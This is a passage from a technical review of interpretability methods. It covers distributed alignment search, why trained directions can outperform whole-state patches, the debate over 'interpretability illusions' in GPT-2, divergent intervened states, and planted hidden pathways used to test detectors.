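| k-means | 67.2 | 72.7 | 22.1 | 14.8 |
| Principal component | 62.7 | 72.7 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

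The four methods that ignore the output recover 63 to 74% on the template, which is good evidence of partial sufficiency, but only 18 to 31% on real reviews. DAS scores higher on both. Adding a second and third dimension to DAS barely changes its recovery on the template and lowers it on real reviews, so the extra dimensions seem to fit the training sentences rather than supply a missing part of sentiment.

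Part of the shortfall comes from other token positions. Tigges and colleagues found that models also collect sentiment information at neutral tokens such as commas. In Pythia-2.8b, removing the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered the logit difference on real reviews by 71%. Removing it only at the commas lowered the difference by 18%, about the same as the 17% drop from replacing the entire state at each comma with an average state, which removes everything specific to the review at those positions.

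### How distributed alignment search trains a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They illustrated the problem it solves with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network's state is the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the state's two entries add up to more than 1.8.

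| Run | State | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, inputs (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| Source, inputs (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the source's first entry | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| Base patched along (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

Copying the first input from the source to the base should change the answer to "true". Replacing the first entry fails because each entry mixes both inputs. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) succeeds because this direction carries the first input alone. In a large model nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it:

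1. Start with a random direction *d*.
2. For a training pair, run the model with a one-direction patch along *d*.
3. Compute a loss, a number that is low when the patched model gives the source's answer.
4. Adjust *d* slightly to lower the loss, leave the model's own weights unchanged, and repeat with further pairs.

DAS trains a subspace of rank *k* by learning a rotation of the state and swapping *k* of the rotated coordinates. The experimenter chooses *k*, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns the number of coordinates.

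The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the source's answer. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 0.90 in the source run. A patch that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.11, but a patch that raises it to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours a direction that overshoots the source run. Tigges and colleagues instead trained their direction to maximise the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

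DAS can also produce effects that the model never learned. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't produce the desired answers in small networks, but it increasingly could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random network has more directions to choose from. Interventions can also create states that no input produces, a related concern that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

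### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz derive the excess from the earlier formula for small changes, in which a one-direction patch has an effect of (*w·d*)(*d*·Δ) and *w* is the sensitivity of the output to each entry of the state. Let *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>n</sub> be perpendicular unit vectors, as many as the state has entries. The change Δ is the sum of its parts along them, so

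*w*·Δ = (*w·d*<sub>1</sub>)(*d*<sub>1</sub>·Δ) + … + (*w·d*<sub>n</sub>)(*d*<sub>n</sub>·Δ).

The left side is the effect of patching the whole state, and each term on the right is the effect of patching one direction. The effect along *d*<sub>1</sub> therefore exceeds the whole-state effect exactly when the other terms sum to a negative number, so that the rest of the change moves the output in the opposite direction.

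Their example has a state with two entries. The inputs differ only in the first entry, so Δ = (1, 0). The output depends equally on both entries, so *w* = (1, 1).

| Patch | Shift of the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0), the direction of Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.71, 0.71), the direction of *w* | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Along (0.92, 0.38), halfway between them | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
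| Along (−0.38, 0.92), perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it shifts the second entry by 0.354, although the two inputs do not differ there. The perpendicular part shifts that entry back by the same amount. The effects of the two parts depend on the axes used to split the change, and with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) they are 1 and 0. The split therefore does not show that the model contains a signal of 1.207 and a separate mechanism that suppresses it.

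The same construction works even if the output doesn't depend on anything the inputs change. With *w* = (0, 1), the whole-state patch has no effect, but a patch along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. The unused-pathway illusion in the next section has this form.

How large the excess can become depends on the angle θ between *w* and Δ. For a direction at an angle φ from Δ towards *w*, the effect is proportional to cos φ · cos(θ − φ), and for the whole state it is proportional to cos θ. The first expression is largest halfway, at φ = θ/2, where the ratio of the two is

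½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At 45 degrees this gives 1.207, as in the example, and at 60 degrees it gives 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7 degrees. The cosine of that angle is about 0.179, so the best direction has ½(1 + 5.59), or about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. Most of what changes between two inputs is nearly perpendicular to what the output depends on, so a direction that combines the two can have a much larger effect than the whole state.

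### Many pairs and several dimensions

The same direction *d* is used for many pairs of inputs, each with its own *w* and Δ. The average effect of a one-direction patch is *d*<sup>T</sup>*Md*, where the matrix *M* is the average of ½(*w*Δ<sup>T</sup> + Δ*w*<sup>T</sup>) over the pairs. The eigenvectors of *M* are perpendicular directions whose average effects are the eigenvalues λ<sub>1</sub> ≥ λ<sub>2</sub> ≥ …. The first eigenvalue is the largest average effect that any direction can have, and the last is the smallest. All the eigenvalues add up to the average effect of the whole-state patch. In the example, they are 1.207 and −0.207.

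For a subspace of rank *k*, the largest possible effect is λ<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>k</sub>. What this maximum implies about a gap or an excess depends on whether the pairs share one output direction *w*.

If they do, *M* has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, and the rest are zero. Adding dimensions to the subspace then can't raise the maximum. It doesn't remove the excess either, because training can exclude the negative direction until the subspace is the entire state.

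If the pairs depend on different output directions, one dimension can be too few. Suppose *w* = Δ = (1, 0) for one pair and *w* = Δ = (0, 1) for another. The whole-state patch has an effect of 1 on each pair, but any single direction has an average effect of ½. Two dimensions give the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz observed something similar in sentences about two people with 20 possible names. A single DAS direction reached a median of only 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect, depending on the model, while a subspace of rank 16 reached 1.13 to 1.60 times. Because the effect can keep rising past 100% as dimensions are added, a trained subspace that scores 100% doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses.

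### The same training with two targets

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the loss causes the excess by training DAS directions from the same random starting points with different losses. They used 90 tasks from six published sources and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They intervened on the readout, which is the state after the last layer at the last position. Patching the whole state there reproduces the total effect exactly.

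The first loss was cross-entropy, and the second was the squared error between the patch's effect and the total effect for that pair, which penalises overshooting as much as falling short. In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction could clearly exceed the total effect. DAS trained with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them, and across all tasks its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With the squared error, its effect was a median of 3.0% away from the total effect.

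The theory also predicted how large the excess could be. In two-answer tasks, the angle measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6% per model, except in Gemma 2 9B. That model passes its scores through a function that limits their size, which makes the linear approximation less accurate. In 27 of the 28 cases where training on cross-entropy failed to exceed the total effect, the base answer was usually "ever", to which the models already gave a probability of less than 1%. This explains the failures, because lowering such a small probability further hardly reduces cross-entropy, even though it increases the logit difference.

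The two usual controls, random directions and held-out prompts, do not reveal this excess. Random directions have almost no effect, so a trained direction easily outperforms them. Testing on held-out prompts removes only the part of an effect that is specific to the training examples. On held-out prompts about places, people and objects, DAS still exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction could exceed it. Changing the prompts more was a more effective control. Directions trained on the movie template reached a median of 0.83 times the total effect when tested on other sentiment templates.

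Counting flipped answers can hide how much more a direction moves the answer than the whole-state patch does. If the patch already flips every answer, a direction with three times its effect gets the same score.

### The 109.8% score, measured again

The published sentiment score is weak evidence that the direction moves the answer more than the whole state does. Tigges and colleagues describe patching the adjective and verb, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found in the code that the score came from patching every position of a layer. Patching the whole state at every position scores exactly 100%, so a true score of 109.8% would exceed the whole state's effect. However, the code trained the direction by patching only the adjective, so training did not directly maximise the effect that the published score measures.

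When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4b, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0 to 137.4%. The interval is wide because each model had only 22 to 28 test prompts and because the score is the best of many layers. Six of the seven models they tested had intervals that included 100%. The seventh, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was clearly below 100%, at 79.0%. Pythia-410m came closest to clearly exceeding 100%, at 198.8%, and its interval includes 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts.

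Even a whole-state patch can exceed 100% of the total effect when it covers a single position. Suppose the output is 3*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are values at two positions and both change from 0 to 1 between the inputs. The total effect is 2, but patching only the first position moves the output by 3, or 150% of the total, because *b* stays at 0 and subtracts nothing. In Pythia-410m, patching the whole states at the adjective and the verb recovered 120.3% and 121.7% of the total effect at two middle layers. These patches involved no training, so the excess comes from the model's response to a mixture of states that neither input produces.

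The right baseline for a learned direction at such a site is therefore the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Using the total effect instead could count part of the site's own effect as an excess, or miss an excess at a site that normally contributes little.

### Excess effects through attention

Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They used cross-entropy to train a direction at each region of a sentence in every second layer. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the input change reaches. The median excess at those 16,489 sites was 0.14 times the total effect.

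Some differences were much larger. On one movie review, Qwen2.5-0.5B had largely stopped using the verb's position by layer 10. Patching the whole state at that position moved the output by only 0.09 times the total effect, while patching along the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 times the total effect.

To find out how the trained direction moves the answer more than the whole state does, Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. This removed 58% of the excess summed over all sites, but only 10% of the summed effect of the whole-state patches. At the verb, the DAS patch had made later positions attend to the verb again, and fixing the weights reduced the patch's effect from 0.86 to 0.09.

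The same geometry applies to attention. An attention head gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights. If *a* is the sensitivity of a position's score to its state, the whole-state patch changes the score by *a*·Δ, and a patch along *d* changes it by (*a·d*)(*d*·Δ). When *a* and Δ are perpendicular, the whole-state patch leaves the score unchanged, but a patch along a direction halfway between them raises it. Raising the score by about 4.6 increases a position's weight from 0.01 to 0.5, so the model copies much more information from a position it would otherwise nearly ignore.

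By contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors kept most of their effect when attention weights were fixed. But they added the same vector to every prompt, whereas the DAS patches here copy a different amount for each pair, and the tasks also differ.

An untrained direction can also move the answer more than the whole state does. With the two-name sentences left out, patches along the untrained difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole-state patches, and patches along the average output sensitivity had 0.93 times. Patches along a direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the whole-state effect, as the two-number example would suggest.

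### The route test

A map of DAS effects shows where a trained direction can change the output, which may not be where the model normally carries the information. To separate the two, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a procedure that they call the route test. For a direction from any method at one site, it has five steps:

1. Measure *e*, the effect of patching along the direction.
2. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the site, first alone and then together with each other region of the same layer. For each combination, subtract the effect of patching the other region by itself. On the training pairs, choose the setting in which the site contributes most.
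3. Measure the site's contribution in that setting on the test pairs. This is the reference, *G*\*.
4. Measure *e* again with all later attention weights fixed.
5. Compute confidence intervals. If *G*\* is clearly above zero, report the ratio *e*/*G*\*, and treat a ratio clearly above 1 as an excess. If *G*\* is not clearly above zero, but *e* is and also clearly exceeds *G*\*, call the site off-route.

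The second step prevents us from dismissing a site that matters only in combination with another, such as component A or B in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. The test compares measured effects, so it does not depend on the linear approximation.

The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first five rows come from a movie review, and the last comes from a sentence about a doctor and a vaccination. The table gives each effect as a multiple of the total effect.

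| Site | Effect along the DAS direction | Reference *G*\* | DAS effect with attention fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | partial effect |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | matches the reference |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | excess, mostly through attention |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | excess, not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 | off-route |
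| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 | off-route |

In the six models, 4,300 sites were off-route for the cross-entropy directions. The median effect at these sites was 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten had an effect above 0.43 times the total. A researcher who ran only the DAS patch could mistake these sites for part of the model's normal computation.

The reference can miss routes because it patches only the last token of a region and combines it with at most one other region. For example, if a model needs three regions together, the test could wrongly label a site off-route. An off-route result also doesn't show whether the pathway is meaningless or one the model would use on other inputs.

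### What the grammar benchmark measured

The same comparison changes how to interpret a well-known ranking of methods. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models. In one task, changing "author" to "authors" in "The author near the senators" should change the next word from "is" to "are". Each method's score is the average change in the log odds of the two answers. For each layer, the benchmark uses the region of the sentence where the method works best, then averages over layers.

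In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42, the difference of means 2.91 and a random direction 0.01. Arora and colleagues suspected that much of DAS's lead came from its training on the output. They repeated the tasks with arbitrary answers, "dog" for a singular subject and "give" for a plural one, and subtracted these scores from the originals. The adjusted score was 2.48 for DAS, 3.79 for the probe and 2.85 for the difference of means. DAS lost its lead because it could get the patched model to produce the arbitrary answers almost as well as the grammatical ones.

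This control adjusts the score for a whole task but doesn't show what each site contributes. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by those of the whole-state patch and found a median ratio of 2.1 to 3.1, depending on model size. On maps they rebuilt for six models, almost all of DAS's lead came from scoring higher than the whole-state patch at the same sites, not from finding better sites.

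They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this in the five smallest models, the difference-of-means score on those tasks rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times the whole-state score. The probes reached 0.96–1.00, and DAS remained at 1.9–3.7.

The corrected figures suggest that one direction can account for nearly all of the average effect of a grammatical feature at a site. That is much more than the 30 to 84% in the tool experiments, probably in part because CausalGym has 400 training pairs per task and changes one feature at a time. But as with the decision whether to call a tool, an average close to 100% can hide differences between pairs. Suppose two pairs change the state by (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output is a weighted sum of the state's components with weights (1, 1).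 Patching the whole state has effects of 2 and 0, while patching along the average change, (1, 0), has an effect of 1 on both pairs. Both methods have an average effect of 1, but patching along the single direction misses the difference between the pairs.

At least one conclusion from the benchmark holds despite the inflated effects. Arora and colleagues traced how Pythia-1b handles sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any" and concluded that the negation moves from "that" to "has" to the main verb over successive layers. The whole-state patches show the same path. DAS adds a misleading trace at "No", where its effect in layers 6 to 8 is still 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while the whole-state patch gives at most 0.06.

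### Training towards the model's natural output

If the loss causes the excess, a different loss should reduce it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed CDAS, which uses a different loss. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS patches states in the same way as DAS but trains the direction to match the probabilities that the source run gives to all next tokens. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the source run gives its answer a probability of 0.90, a patch that raises it to 0.99 has a higher loss than one that reproduces 0.90.

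This largely removes the overshoot at the readout. The median effect of CDAS directions was 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model. Individual results still ranged from −0.15 to 1.95, because CDAS matches a whole distribution rather than the difference between two answers.

At most sites inside the network, the source run's output is the wrong training target. That output reflects the change at every position, whereas a single site normally carries only part of it, so a direction trained to reproduce the complete output there has to add influence that the site doesn't normally have. At 4,630 sites, the whole-state patch had no clear positive effect even in its best combination. CDAS was off-route by the route test at 3,720 of these sites, cross-entropy at 4,300, and a squared error aimed at the total effect at 4,354. CDAS also had smaller effects at these sites, with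 a median of 0.02 times the total effect.

Throughout the network, patching along a trained direction had nearly the same effect as patching the whole state only when the training loss was the squared difference between the two effects at the same site. This loss sets the size of the effect but does not identify the direction the model uses. In the two-number example, patches along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an effect of 1, but the inputs differ only along the first.

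## Indirect objects: a direction that acts through a pathway the model does not use

In the sentiment experiments, patching along a trained direction often moved the output further than patching the whole state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a more extreme case, where patching one direction in a component has a clear effect but replacing the component's whole activation has almost none. They concluded that the patch activates a pathway the model does not normally use, and called this an interpretability illusion. Other researchers have reproduced the central measurement but disagree that it shows an illusion.

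### A signal about the order of two names

In the indirect object identification task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Makelov and colleagues studied this task in GPT-2 small, relying on an earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues (2023). In that analysis, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the last token's state that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

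This block computes 3,072 numbers, its hidden activations, and multiplies them by a matrix of output weights to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the hidden activations and another in the state after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence wording.

Each patch copies activations between two prompts that differ only in the order of the names. "Mary" is correct in both, so the two runs have similar logit differences, and recovery as defined earlier would divide by a number close to zero. Makelov and colleagues instead measured the percentage by which the patch lowers the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name. At 100% the average difference is zero, and at 200% it is fully reversed.

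| Patch | Decrease of the logit difference | Answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the hidden activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output weights use | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output weights ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
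| Only the part that the name-copying heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all the hidden activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, but changing them along one direction removed almost half of the logit difference. In the residual stream, the two interventions had similar effects.

### How two inactive parts make an active direction

A one-direction patch needs inputs that differ along the direction and an output that responds to it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from separate parts:

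- The disconnected part varies with the input, but later computation ignores it. The block has plenty of room for such directions, because its output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768 and therefore ignore at least 2,304 perpendicular directions.
- The dormant part would change the output if it varied, but it has nearly the same value for both inputs.

An example with two numbers shows what happens when a direction combines them. The inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output equals the second entry, so its sensitivity is *w* = (0, 1). The first axis is disconnected and the second is dormant. A patch along the diagonal *d* = (0.71, 0.71) works as follows:

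1. The coordinate along *d* changes by *d*·Δ = 0.71, entirely because of the first entry.
2. The patch adds this amount along *d*, which shifts the state by 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5).
3. The output ignores the shift in the first entry but responds to the shift in the second, so it rises by ½.

| Patch | Shift of the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 0), the disconnected axis | (1, 0) | 0 |
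| Along (0, 1), the dormant axis | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | ½ |
| Along (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) | −½ |

Here *w* and Δ are at a right angle, which is the limiting case of the geometry in the previous section, so the effect is again largest halfway between them. Makelov and colleagues therefore expected the strongest such direction to contain equal amounts of the part that the output weights map to zero and the part that affects their output. In GPT-2, these parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, respectively.

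Using more dimensions did not remove the problem. Patching a trained 100-dimensional subspace of the hidden activations lowered the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 basis vectors into a part that the output weights use and a part that they do not, and patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by these parts. The effect fell to 17%. A larger subspace can have a smaller effect for the reason shown in the two-number example. Patching both axes there copies both entries from the source, which is the same as patching the whole state and has an effect of 0. In the residual stream, a similar split changed the effect little, from 190% to 200%.

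### Evidence that the block is a bystander

The −8% result alone does not prove that the block is inactive, since two parts of it could carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested a feed-forward block with random weights. They trained a direction in the random block's hidden activations and added the resulting change in its output to the real block's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction did. The effect therefore depends only on the block's position between heads that write the signal and heads that use it, not on anything the block learned.

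They expect the same in many other blocks. If two components exchange a signal through the residual stream, a block between them also receives it, and some direction in the block's hidden activations will usually vary with it. The block's output weights can also write along nearly any direction in the residual stream, including the one that carries the signal. DAS only has to combine a hidden direction that varies with the signal and one that the output weights map to the signal's direction in the residual stream.

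Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction in a feed-forward block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore, and patching all the block's hidden activations had a negligible effect. They also proved that every such patch has an equivalent edit to the block's output weights. This could explain why other researchers had found that editing a block's weights can change a fact even if the model does not seem to store it there.

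Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead, where no earlier component can pass a signal around the patched state at the same position. In further checks of their residual-stream direction, only the heads that write the order signal contributed differently along it for the two name orders. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive.

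Intervening on the residual stream reduces the risk but does not remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that even the validated direction has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Part of its effect may therefore be an excess of the kind described in the previous section.

### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their main objection is that a direction can correctly describe how the model works even if the next weights ignore a large part of it. Inputs usually change a model's activations along many directions, and the next weights need not use all of them. They regard the effects that Makelov and colleagues found as facts about distributed representations that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

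They illustrate this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues built. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the real route, the first as disconnected and the second as dormant. Suppose we patch activations from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5, since 2×2 + 1 = 5.

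Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that does not affect the output and checking whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the supposedly correct direction, (0, 0, 1). The part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. They conclude that the test rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

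The 20% figure, however, depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues used the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, without rescaling it to 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a unit vector. With a unit vector, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the patch has its full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to weaken the effect further, but it strengthens it. Their broader point still holds in this network, because the diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test. The output uses only one direction, so removing the ignored part and rescaling turns both candidates into the same vector.

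Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels in this example depend on the choice of axes. After a rotation of the hidden numbers, the diagonal becomes the axis that carries the input, and one of the other two axes is disconnected and the other dormant. The example also differs from the GPT-2 case in an important way, since patching all three hidden numbers has the full effect, while patching all the hidden activations in GPT-2 does not.

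#### How strong is the evidence from GPT-2?

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The direction in the feed-forward block switched only 4.2% of the answers, while the model completes about 91% of the sentences correctly without intervention. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. A percentage decrease in the logit difference can look large even when the model's preference barely changes. For example, lowering the probability of one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference.

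That example starts with the two names almost equally likely, though, whereas GPT-2's average logit difference of about 3.5 makes the correct name roughly 33 times as likely as the repeated one. Makelov and colleagues also argue that we should not expect a single component to switch many answers, because several heads contribute to the answer. Wu and colleagues' own replication supports this. A direction trained on the combined attention output of layer 8 switched about 48% of the answers, but directions trained on single heads switched none, even in the two most important heads. A low switching rate is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role.

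The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts. The experiment shows that DAS can construct a direction of this kind, but not that it would do so when trained on many facts.

#### An inactive block or two cancelling signals?

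Both groups agree that the feed-forward block contains little usable information about the order of the names, but they disagree about what the 46.7% effect means. The last two rows of the two-number table can be described either as a state that contains nothing the output uses, or as a state that contains two signals, with effects of +½ and −½, that always cancel. Both descriptions have the same algebra, and patching along one diagonal separates the two signals.

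Makelov and colleagues prefer the first description because exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common and would have to occur in nearly every block between two communicating components. They admit that this argument depends on treating heads and feed-forward blocks as natural units of explanation, and that some attention heads do counteract others. Wu and colleagues do not give any set of axes this special status and would count a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure.

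One way to avoid the problem is to choose directions without considering their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a state into subspaces that share as little information as possible. This should exclude the diagonal split, since in the two-number example the coordinate along one diagonal always determines the coordinate along the other. The paper gives this as one reason to trust its patches, and the fact that it patches the residual stream as another.

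### States that no input produces

In the two-number example, the inputs produce the states (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the diagonal patch produces (0.5, 0.5), which neither input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, where they call an intervened state divergent if it lies outside the range of states the model produces on natural inputs.

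Divergence from the natural distribution is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Replacing the second entry of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual entries between states will eventually produce a state outside the natural region, unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured divergence in language models after three interventions: adding a difference of means, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS. All three shifted the distribution of states by more than the natural variation between samples.

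A divergent state is often harmless, for example when the change has no effect on the output of the next weights. Whether a divergence matters also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is compatible with the claim that a direction can control an answer, but it undermines the claim that the model ordinarily produces the answer through that direction.

Grant and colleagues use a small network to show that even an untrained direction can activate a hidden pathway. Three units receive a state with four entries. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers A if the outputs sum to more than zero. The average difference between the A states and the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

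| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the average difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference changes both B states to A. In the first case it works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. In the second it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A state. The answers alone would not reveal which unit was responsible. A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context value and a third answer, C, to the network, the active third unit produced C at context values between 0.75 and 1, where natural states never produce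 it.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a training loss to DAS. When a patch is meant to give a state the values *u* and *v* of two variables, the loss penalises the patched state's distance from the average of natural states that already have those values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the patches' success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this loss alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on classes not used to train them. But the loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for distinguishing them.

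### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Testing such a method requires cases in which the true mechanism is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) creates them by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway has 24 units, and a unit activates only if its input exceeds the highest value on any test prompt, so the models' answers to these prompts do not change. The prompts require a choice between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she".

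After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If an intervention produced the intended answer but the answer changed back without these units, they counted it as a success through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patches, difference-of-means additions and patches along DAS directions, many at exaggerated strengths.

The planted units acted on the output in four ways. Some wrote to the residual stream directly, some drove one existing neuron, and others spread their influence over 64 neurons. In the hardest version, they influenced 128 neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

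#### Distance is a poor warning sign

An obvious way to detect successes through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the intervened state lies from the nearest natural state. On the pronoun task, this gave an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so these successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the state can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

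In unmodified models, too, the size of a patch is a poor guide to whether it acts through a pathway the model uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a one-direction patch never changes a state by more than the whole-state patch does, but it can still activate an unused pathway.

Liu and Chen propose looking at later layers instead. Their method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, has three steps:

1. Record the range of each later feed-forward neuron in natural runs that give the same answer as the intervened run.
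2. Repeat the intervention, but force every neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears, relative to a typical natural preference.

A second version starts by replacing each layer's activations with a close match built from similar natural activations, which can also remove unusual combinations. The table shows the AUROC for identifying successes that come from the wrong mechanism on the pronoun task.

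| Model | Distance, directly writing units | Range test, directly writing units | Range test, in-range pathways | Second version, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The good results for units that write directly follow partly from how the correct label is defined. These units are always inactive in natural runs, so the range test switches them off, and Liu and Chen define the correct label in nearly the same way. The in-range pathways are a fairer test. On these, the second version helps in the Pythia models, but no detector works reliably in Qwen on this task.

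#### Training finds the shortcut

On the pronoun task, DAS directions trained with the planted pathways present acted mostly through those pathways. Excluding the in-range version, the pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer in 81 to 100% of these directions' successes. On the verb task, that share of successes ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen, so the result also depends on how easily the optimiser can use the model's own mechanism.

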